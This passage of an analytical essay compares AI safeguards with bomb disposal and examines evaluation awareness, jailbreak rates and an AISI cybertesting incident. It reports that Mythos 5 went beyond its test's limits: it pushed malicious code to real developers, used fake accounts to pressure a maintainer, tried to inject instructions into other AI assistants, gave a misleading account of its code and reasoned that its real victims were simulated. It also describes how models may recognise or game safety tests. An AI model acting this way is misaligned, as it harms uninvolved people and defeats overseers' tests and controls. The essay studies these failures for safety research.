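The claim that safeguards are weakening has less support. On the best-defended models they seem to have become stronger, at least against the same kinds of attack. The evidence includes AISI's two times and a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in which GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with 99 per cent.

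Other models have improved much less. AISI found that basic jailbreaks anyone could discover still worked on some recent systems. The public can also become less protected, even as every safeguard improves, if capable models without good safeguards become more common.

Harm can increase for reasons unrelated to safeguards, such as better models or more users. According to CyberScoop, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but described them as faster, cheaper and more persistent versions of familiar attacks. If many of these attacks used open models, the rise is weak evidence of whether the filters on Fable 5 or GPT-6 were working.

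A safeguard can also fail without adding to the harm. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A common scale would make reports from different companies easier to compare, but a company scoring its own failures has a reason to score them low.

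### What is missing from the record

An attacker with a working jailbreak has good reason to hide it. A ZUS 40 that worked left an explosion as evidence, but a successful jailbreak may leave only a conversation that no monitor flagged. The number of known failures is therefore a minimum, and it can rise simply because developers look harder.

Safeguards can look weaker in tests than they are in ordinary use, because testers have inside information and don't risk being banned. This effect is easier to allow for, since developers usually describe the access they gave testers.

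Companies also decide much of what becomes public. They do publish some bad news, as OpenAI did when it included AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 in its own document. But a company chooses the testers and sets the threshold for a serious finding. OpenAI reported that four private firms had found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met the company's criteria. Those criteria included a check on how much a jailbreak reduced the model's ability, so the firms may still have gotten forbidden answers.

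Independent testing also has gaps. AISI publishes its times without naming the models, so outsiders cannot follow one developer's progress. AISI also paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after an incident during testing and was ready to resume most of its work only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

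Access to new models may be a longer-lasting problem. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that neither company would let AISI test its new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. AISI could presumably still test a model after release, as any customer can, but without the inside information that helped it find jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before that model was public.

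## Models that recognise safety tests

A model may also be able to tell when it is taking a pre-release test, and better access for AISI would not solve that problem. In this case, the model corresponds to the bomb and the tester to the disposal officer.

A model can pass a test it ought to fail in at least three ways, which I will call recognition, selection and contamination.

 Each needs a different remedy.

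Recognition, or evaluation awareness, means that the model infers from its surroundings that someone is testing it. An email address at a company that doesn't exist, or a password left somewhere too convenient, could reveal a test. Of the three, only recognition resembles a device sensing the disposal officer, as the Type 50 fuze did.

Selection can produce a model that passes safety tests without recognising them. Developers test a model repeatedly during training and keep the changes that improve its results, but some of those changes may improve the results without making the model safer. Similarly, a factory that rejected every clock an inspector could hear ticking would ship some clocks that had stopped and some that ticked too quietly to hear, even if nobody had tried to make a quiet clock.

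Contamination happens when test questions, or descriptions of a test, end up in the text a model is trained on. The model may then answer correctly because the answer was in that text. A published description could also help a later model recognise the test.

Testers can reduce contamination by writing new scenarios and keeping them private. These precautions do less to prevent recognition, because a new test can look as artificial as the old one. Selection may still be a problem if the model has learned what testers generally reward.

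### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a safety test is to ask it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI gave eight models simulated cybersecurity challenges and then asked them an open question about the purpose of the exercise. The real purpose was to test alignment, which is whether a model reliably acts as people intend and keeps within the limits they set. Claude Mythos 5 identified this as at least part of the purpose in 45 per cent of its answers.

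That figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent figure for real work. A model that gave the same answer on roughly 40 per cent of its real jobs would be close to guessing, while one that gave it on roughly 1 per cent would be fairly good at spotting tests.

Even the better model would usually be wrong when it suspected a test. If one job in 1,000 is a test, a million jobs include 1,000 tests, of which it would identify 450. It would also mistake about 9,990 real jobs for tests, so only about 4 per cent of its suspicions would be right. These mistakes matter if the model takes more risks when it thinks nothing around it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI as reporting that a model's reasoning showed awareness of a simulation 0.76 per cent of the time during real work inside the company.

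Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the challenges. The written reasoning cannot show whether the model rarely considered the idea until someone asked, or recognised the test without writing that down.

A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic searches this activity for signs that a model has recognised a test, even when it doesn't mention one. Researchers then suppress those signals and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it behaves worse, recognising the test was probably reducing its bad behaviour. But suppressing any internal signal might disrupt a model in other ways, so researchers also need to suppress unrelated signals by a similar amount and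 compare the results.

None of these methods gives a reliable total. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In the best-documented case, a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. This happened between 25 and 28 July 2026, while AISI was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' cybersecurity classifiers to measure the most they could do. Both were common practice, and no model had to break out of its test environment to reach the internet.

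An error in some of the instructions put the intended route to the flag off limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the error made the challenge very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and looked there for a project that might supply the machine's software. It chose a project belonging to developers who had nothing to do with the test.

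Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants into running harmful instructions. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model called the problems in its code an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to put the malicious code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and the attack continued until the run reached its length limit.

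AISI's security team discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, when it noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system designed to watch the models' actions as they happened.

AISI then checked all 122 runs and found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test, spread across 10 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions and Mythos 5 took the other 17. In one run, a model left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

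Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. The faulty instructions probably contributed, but they can't fully explain these actions, because in some runs the model took them even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Replays with a target described as real

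During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had good reason to think they were simulated, the main fault would lie with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues examined this by replaying the attack from just before the model submitted its malicious code.

On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from this point in the run and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's next actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

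Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. But when the researchers stopped it and asked it directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to usually answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary. This reduced attacks from 25 in 25 replays to 3 in 25, so a direct prohibition worked far better than any amount of information about the victim. With so few replays, the true rate under the prohibition could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Developers would normally put such a rule in the model's main instructions, where it might work better.

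Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments for its conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, used 90 per cent of the time, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found were for the maintainer being simulated, and this conclusion allowed the attack to continue.

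Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, which would be an example of selection. They acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is indirect, since they don't have the details of Anthropic's training.

Some of the attacks may have a simpler explanation. Across the models that continued attacking in the replays, explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, so in many cases the model may not have considered such harm until the researchers asked about it. A model that never considers the victim is still dangerous, but it is not hiding anything from its testers.

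### Newer models

AISI also wrote 100 simulated challenges to check whether the attack was a one-off result of one badly configured challenge. Each included an unrelated outsider whom the model could attack, and AISI ran each one several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
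|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

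GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. The last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because about three quarters of its runs ended early at its text limit.

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) did much better than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, both in their reasoning and when the researchers asked, so AISI can't tell how much of the improvement is real. Opus 5.5 never continued attacking in the replays of the original attack, but a manual reading of its reasoning suggested that this was partly because it was aware that it might be in a test.

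Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident on the same day as AISI. It called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and its replays also showed newer models starting the attack far less often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had repeatedly guessed at a password for the evaluation computer in six of the other eight runs. In five, it had tried to plant instructions for an AI that might review its code.

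The two organisations differ mainly over why the newer models improved. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI thinks the models may simply have recognised the test. Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but it has an interest in the more flattering explanation. Both explanations could be true, and neither set of replays distinguishes between them.

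The reports' agreement on what happened is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be, because both reports examine the same runs and the researchers shared their findings as they worked. AISI has given the transcripts to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent review.

### Recognition and behaviour outside the test

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave worse outside it. A driver who notices a speed camera may have been keeping to the limit anyway. The newer Anthropic models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping, which is some evidence that they would also stop in real work.

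A small calculation shows how much recognition would have to hide. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test and attacks at a rate r when it doesn't. If it recognises a share a of its tests, the measured rate m is:

m = (1 − a) × r

Mythos 5.1 had a measured rate of 0.3 per cent. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests, its rate in the others would be 3 per cent. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 60 per cent, it would have to recognise 99.5 per cent of the tests. So some real improvement seems likely. But near-total recognition isn't impossible, especially if the model often recognises tests without saying so, and a model that recognised every test could have any rate outside them.

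Comparing the runs where a model mentioned a test with those where it did not would only partly help, because models may be most suspicious when the opportunity to do harm is most blatant, and testers would learn the most from good behaviour in those runs.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked partly because it had concluded that there was nobody to hurt. A model should be more careful if it suspects that testers are checking its conduct but could be less careful if it suspects that its surroundings are fake, so testers need to measure the two suspicions separately. Even if GPT-6 Astra was right that it was in a simulation, its attacks still broke its instructions.

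Pre-release tests can miss a serious problem even when a model shows little sign of recognising them, as happened with Mythos 5. In the safety document for its June 2026 release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Weeks later Mythos 5 was attacking strangers' software, and in AISI's 100 challenges it tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. It seldom mentioned alignment tests in those challenges, so a likelier explanation than test recognition is that its good behaviour on shorter or easier tasks did not carry over to long, difficult ones.

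The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### More realistic tests

The obvious way to stop models recognising tests is to make the tests look more like real work, but the realism required keeps increasing. On the same 100 AISI challenges, GPT-5.5 stated that its results were fabricated in fewer than 10 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 89 per cent. The test became less useful because the models changed, without anyone leaking how it worked.

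Starting from a record of real work should make a test harder for the model to recognise. AISI's replays started from the summary from the actual incident, but a simulator had to invent everything that happened next. GPT-6 Astra was still so suspicious that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

Testers can also imitate a particular workplace. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs at an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of its safety research. UK AISI has since expanded these tests and used them on early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. A model could avoid sabotage because it recognised the test, so a finding of no sabotage is only as convincing as the simulation. Evidence of sabotage would be harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad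 behaviour seriously even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 had written the same thing about real people.

Training a model simply to stop mentioning tests would be a mistake, because training against a detector can teach the model to hide what the detector is designed to find.

Another approach is to search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside company had told the models in its tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such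 attacks are rare, though in most of the records the model probably had no opportunity for one. The records also came largely from tests and training rather than customers.

Such a search depends on the monitor recognising an attack when it reads about one. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. The alarm that exposed the July attack responded to network traffic, so the model's explanations did not affect it.

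AISI now requires a specific reason before it gives a model internet access during a test, and is adding monitors that can block an action as it happens. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. These controls would have protected the GitHub developers even if the model had complete information about them. But a restricted network gives a model one more clue that it is in a test, so AISI is trying to build controls that keep tests as realistic as possible.

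## How a trained model differs from a fixed device

A German fuze dug up in London had the same clock, switches and wiring as when it left the factory. A language model can refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in the next, and its developer can retrain it a week later. This difference could seriously weaken the comparison, but only if it affects what made disposal methods stop working.

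### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy uses a fairly well-known case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. In the basic form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the source and target are alike in some ways, the source has a further feature, and we conclude that the target has it too. Here the source is bomb disposal, the target is AI safety, and the further feature is that protective measures weaken as the other side learns about them.

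Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logic as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too.

Another philosopher, Mary Hesse, proposed a better test. The known similarities must be causally connected to the further feature in the source, and the target must not be known to lack any essential part of that cause. This test is probably too strict, because it would rule out Benjamin Franklin's reasoning in 1749. He predicted that metal points would attract lightning because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve other ways, but he knew of no cause linking those twelve to the attraction. Paul Bartha's later version accepts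 other kinds of connection, such as a mathematical proof, but still requires checking whether a critical part of the connection is missing from the target. Bartha (2020) also agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no general formula can separate good analogies from bad ones, so each case has to be judged on its facts.

Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to someone who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the drinker had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined it. A crane resembles a lift much more than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the chance to examine the crane mattered more than that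 resemblance.

In bomb disposal, a method was likely to stop working under these conditions:

- The bomb-makers learned something about the method, or at least that their bombs were failing.
- They could use that knowledge in the next bomb.
- The method depended on a part of the bomb that they could change.
- The disposal teams could not replace the method quickly enough.

A difference weakens the comparison with AI if it removes one of these conditions, and strengthens it if it makes one easier to meet. That bombs contain explosives and models produce text is irrelevant in itself. The wartime evidence for the whole chain is weak, because Germany probably had its first traps before it knew of any British method. The IRA's changes of radio frequency in response to jamming are a much better example.

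### The dispute over AI analogies

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, electricity and a nuclear weapon. It argues that analogies are more or less suitable for a purpose, rather than right or wrong. The choice of analogy can still affect policy. The survey describes a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups recommended law-and-order measures, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health.

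Some writers on AI risk want far fewer analogies. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* refers readers to an essay by Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead people who mistake them for evidence. Critics often complain that people choose analogies to suit the conclusion they want. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that grows up to maul its owner could equally have chosen a golden retriever puppy, since developers select models for good behaviour somewhat as breeders select dogs. But people have domesticated very few species, so the retriever is hand-picked too.

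Defenders of analogies reply that the alternative is often no better. Nobody has a tested theory of how future AI systems will behave, so anyone who claims to extrapolate from current trends is also relying on informal judgement. An analogy at least makes the comparison explicit, so others can look for the flaw. A ban on analogies would also exclude the useful ones.

Both sides have a point, depending on what the analogy is for. The example of a chimpanzee is enough to show that a friendly young animal might become dangerous, but not how likely an AI system is to do so. Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha's book on analogy, describes analogies as weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and notes that people tend to use them in fields they don't yet understand well. So where an experiment on an AI safeguard exists, it should count for more than an analogy with bombs.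 For example, Nasr and colleagues found that full knowledge of a hidden check raised attackers' success from 76 to 95 per cent, and evidence from the Blitz isn't needed to support that finding.

Critics could also say that bomb disposal is a selectively chosen example. A developer who wanted a more reassuring one could pick email spam filters. Spammers can test messages against these filters, but providers retrain them constantly, and they keep most inboxes usable.

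People also disagree about whether AI developers face an opponent at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, wants researchers to adopt the "security mindset" of computer security, which assumes that someone is looking for every weakness. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope answers that machine learning is unlike computer security, and that people manage most other things, including raising children, without that mindset. On this view, the training process is no more an adversary than gravity is to a bridge-builder. Yudkowsky's defenders can accept that and still worry that training might produce a model that works against its developer. A comment on *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* sides with Yudkowsky on the comparison, ranking computer security among the best places to learn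 about the problems AI safety will face.

This dispute hardly affects the analogy when the bomb-maker stands for someone misusing the model, because people who write jailbreaks are real opponents. It matters much more when the bomb stands for the model itself.

Differences between two cases can also be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz concluded that a comparison can serve as a warning even when the two cases are not very alike, and that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself informative.

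### What a developer can do that a disposal officer could not

A bomb-maker decides how a bomb will work before anyone plants or drops it, but a model's behaviour depends on the wording of a request, the rest of the conversation, the tools available and any later training. This mostly favours attackers, who need only one context in which the safeguards fail, while the developer has to consider every context. But developers can use context too. A plain instruction not to attack reduced the number of replays in which Mythos 5 attacked from 25 out of 25 to three.

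Being able to copy and replay a model gives its developer a strong advantage. A disposal officer often had only one attempt, beside a live bomb, and George Styles had to obtain a replica before he could practise safely. A developer can run a thousand copies of a model in the same situation, then change one detail and run them again. Souly and colleagues gave models simulated jobs at an AI company and varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how much freedom the model had and whether it faced replacement.

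Repetition also makes it possible to estimate how often something goes wrong. Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver malicious code in any of AISI's 300 runs. If its true rate were 1 per cent and the runs were independent, the chance of 300 clean runs would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

So the model's true rate of attack in similar situations is probably below 1 per cent. No officer could have tried a method on 300 bombs before deciding whether to trust it. But a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 attacks in a million such jobs. The estimate also doesn't apply to real work if the model recognised the tests.

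Developers and testers can also review records of what models have done, whereas a fuze that exploded left much less to study. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. When Anthropic searched its own records, it found the four incidents it already knew about, which is some evidence that the search worked.

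Looking inside a model is less informative than looking inside a fuze. An X-ray of a flying bomb showed Hudson's team a Type 17 clock, and they knew what that clock did. A developer can read every parameter of a model and still not know how it will behave in a new situation.

The British had to manufacture each new tool and get it to teams around the country, and Clifford Green was still using a hammer and cold chisel months after the clock-stopper was invented. When a model runs only on computers its developer controls, the developer can retrain a filter once and apply it to every customer. A faulty update spreads just as fast, but the developer can usually reverse it.

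None of this helps with downloaded copies. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex facilities, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Hatz also reports that such a release has no direct nuclear parallel. It has no close parallel in bomb disposal either. An army that captured a fuze could learn to copy it, but still had to build each copy.

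Finally, the developer made the model, whereas the bomb disposal officer faced a fuze made by the enemy. The British had to wait for a dud to find out what was in a new fuze. A developer chooses the training data, can leave a dangerous subject out of it entirely, and can keep earlier versions of the model for comparison. This advantage is limited because nobody chose most of a model's parameters individually, whereas a German engineer could have explained the reason for every switch in his fuze. Anthropic, for example, misjudged how its own model, Mythos 5, would behave on long tasks.

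### Cheap attempts and the lack of a safe state

Attackers on AI safeguards can fail with little consequence and try again, which bomb-makers rarely could, so a good result against known attacks is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside tester made harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that Fable 5 complied with none of them. But within three days of the model's release, Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards.

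With a hosted model, each failed attempt leaves a record. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This plan only works for hosted models, because an attacker who works on a downloaded copy leaves no record for the developer.

Attackers also benefit because a model in use has no clear safe state. Once an officer had steamed the explosive out of a bomb or blown it up in an empty field, the job was finished, and nobody needed the bomb to keep working. A developer can make a model completely safe only by switching it off. Short of that, each safeguard has to separate harmful requests from useful ones, and some requests could be either. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by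 isolating toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine also requires growing the germ it protects against. An attacker can pretend to be doing such work, and retraining a filter won't solve the problem when the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes.

### Specimens and design lines

Fixed bombs still defeated disposal methods, which answers the objection that bombs are fixed and models are not. Each device, such as the ZUS 40, was fixed, but the German designers kept improving their designs, up to the Y fuze of 1943, so the series of designs could adapt.

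A released version of a model is also more fixed than it looks, because its parameters don't normally change while people use it. It makes more sense to compare one bomb with one version, and a line of fuzes with a series of versions or attacks. The comparison then depends on what plays the role of the German fuze designers.

Attackers are the closest match to the fuze designers. They see which jailbreaks fail, alter them and share the ones that work, so jailbreaks develop through successive versions much as the fuzes did. Attackers can also go through many more revisions in a day than a fuze factory could in a year.

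Training could produce a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose 10 per cent of the candidate versions of a model are unsafe, and a safety test passes all the safe ones and a fifth of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 candidates, 90 safe and two unsafe ones pass, so about 2.2 per cent of the survivors are unsafe. If the developer builds the next versions from these survivors, and the new versions inherit whatever let the survivors pass, repeating the test will remove none of the unsafe ones, though a different test might. The British discharger was similarly no help against a fuze it could not drain, however carefully the team used it, although the German designer of that fuze intended it to explode.

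The model can also adapt during a single task, which no wartime fuze could do. Mythos 5 tried the permitted ways to get the flag, failed, and then went looking for a real software project. This adaptation usually ends with the task unless something outside the model, such as a notes file, preserves it. Anthropic found that letting Fable 5 keep notes in files improved its play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

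The evidence that attackers adapt is much stronger than the evidence that training or use makes models better at evading safeguards. But bomb disposal is least useful as a guide to the model's own adaptation, because disposal teams never had to deal with a bomb that adapted.

### The differences side by side

The last column of the table gives the effect on the argument that safeguards weaken as opponents learn about them.

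| Feature | Bomb disposal | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after release | Fixed in each bomb | Varies with context, and the developer can retrain it | Varies with context, and anyone can retrain it | Mostly strengthens it |
| Copying and replay | Often one dangerous attempt | The developer can repeat tests safely | Attackers can repeat tests too | Weakens it for hosted models |
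| Updates | New tools reach teams slowly | One update covers every user | Updates don't reach existing copies unless users install them | Weakens it for hosted models only |
| Failed attacks | Expensive and dangerous for the bomber | Cheap, but they leave records | Cheap and private | Strengthens it, especially for open weights |
| Maker | The enemy | The developer | The developer, then anyone who alters a copy | Weakens it somewhat |
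| Safe state | Explosive removed or destroyed | Only switching the model off | The developer cannot switch copies off | Strengthens it |
| Source of adaptation | Designers of the next bomb | Attackers, and possibly training or the model in use | The same, plus people who alter copies | Answers the objection that bombs are fixed |

### A content filter as an example

The biology filter on Fable 5 shows how these differences work together. In the bomb disposal analogy, a person trying to misuse the model is the bomb-maker, and the filter is the render-safe procedure. When the filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

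Bomb disposal suggests that the filter will weaken if Anthropic leaves it alone, and the comparison holds well here. An attacker learns from the notice that an attempt has failed. He can then change the wording and apparent purpose of his next request, though not the information he needs. For the filter to weaken, Anthropic must also respond too slowly. It can retrain the filter centrally, so the outcome depends largely on how soon someone notices a successful attack.

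The case for secrecy applies less well to AI. Anthropic at first hid another set of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered work on developing advanced language models. In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to develop because they must withstand probing by attackers. It said it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false alarms. The British kept their disposal methods secret for much the same reason. But Anthropic, unlike a bomb disposal team, had customers, and they objected. Within days or weeks of the launch, the company announced that users would see every time a request went to another model.

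A developer may be able to keep some of the benefit of secrecy by monitoring a request instead of blocking it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides whether to allow, monitor or block cybersecurity requests. A user whose request is only monitored probably gets no sign of it, so the developer can learn from an attacker's attempts without revealing how the safeguard responds, but the attacker still gets an answer.

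Disposal teams could usually choose the cautious option, but an AI filter that does the same blocks many harmless requests. Fable 5's filter originally blocked almost all biology requests, and retraining later cut the number blocked by about 85 per cent. Apart from that 85 per cent, the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose people send a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. The old filter blocks 99 of the harmful ones and 900,000 harmless ones, and the new filter blocks 95 and 135,000. The new filter then allows 765,000 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones, so it is better only if a harmful answer does less damage than about 190,000 needless blocks. A developer has to make a judgement of this kind, and for a biological weapon the old filter might well be better. Anthropic defended the broad filter on similar grounds, arguing that the alternative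 was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

If Anthropic released the model's weights, hardly any of this would apply, because the download would not include the filter. The most useful lesson from bomb disposal would then be to remove the explosive, which here means leaving dangerous biology out of the model's training.

Even a hosted filter needs more work whenever the model behind it improves. Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity than Fable 5, so Anthropic gave its cybersecurity filter a wider safety margin. The filter still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in the category it considers most severe.
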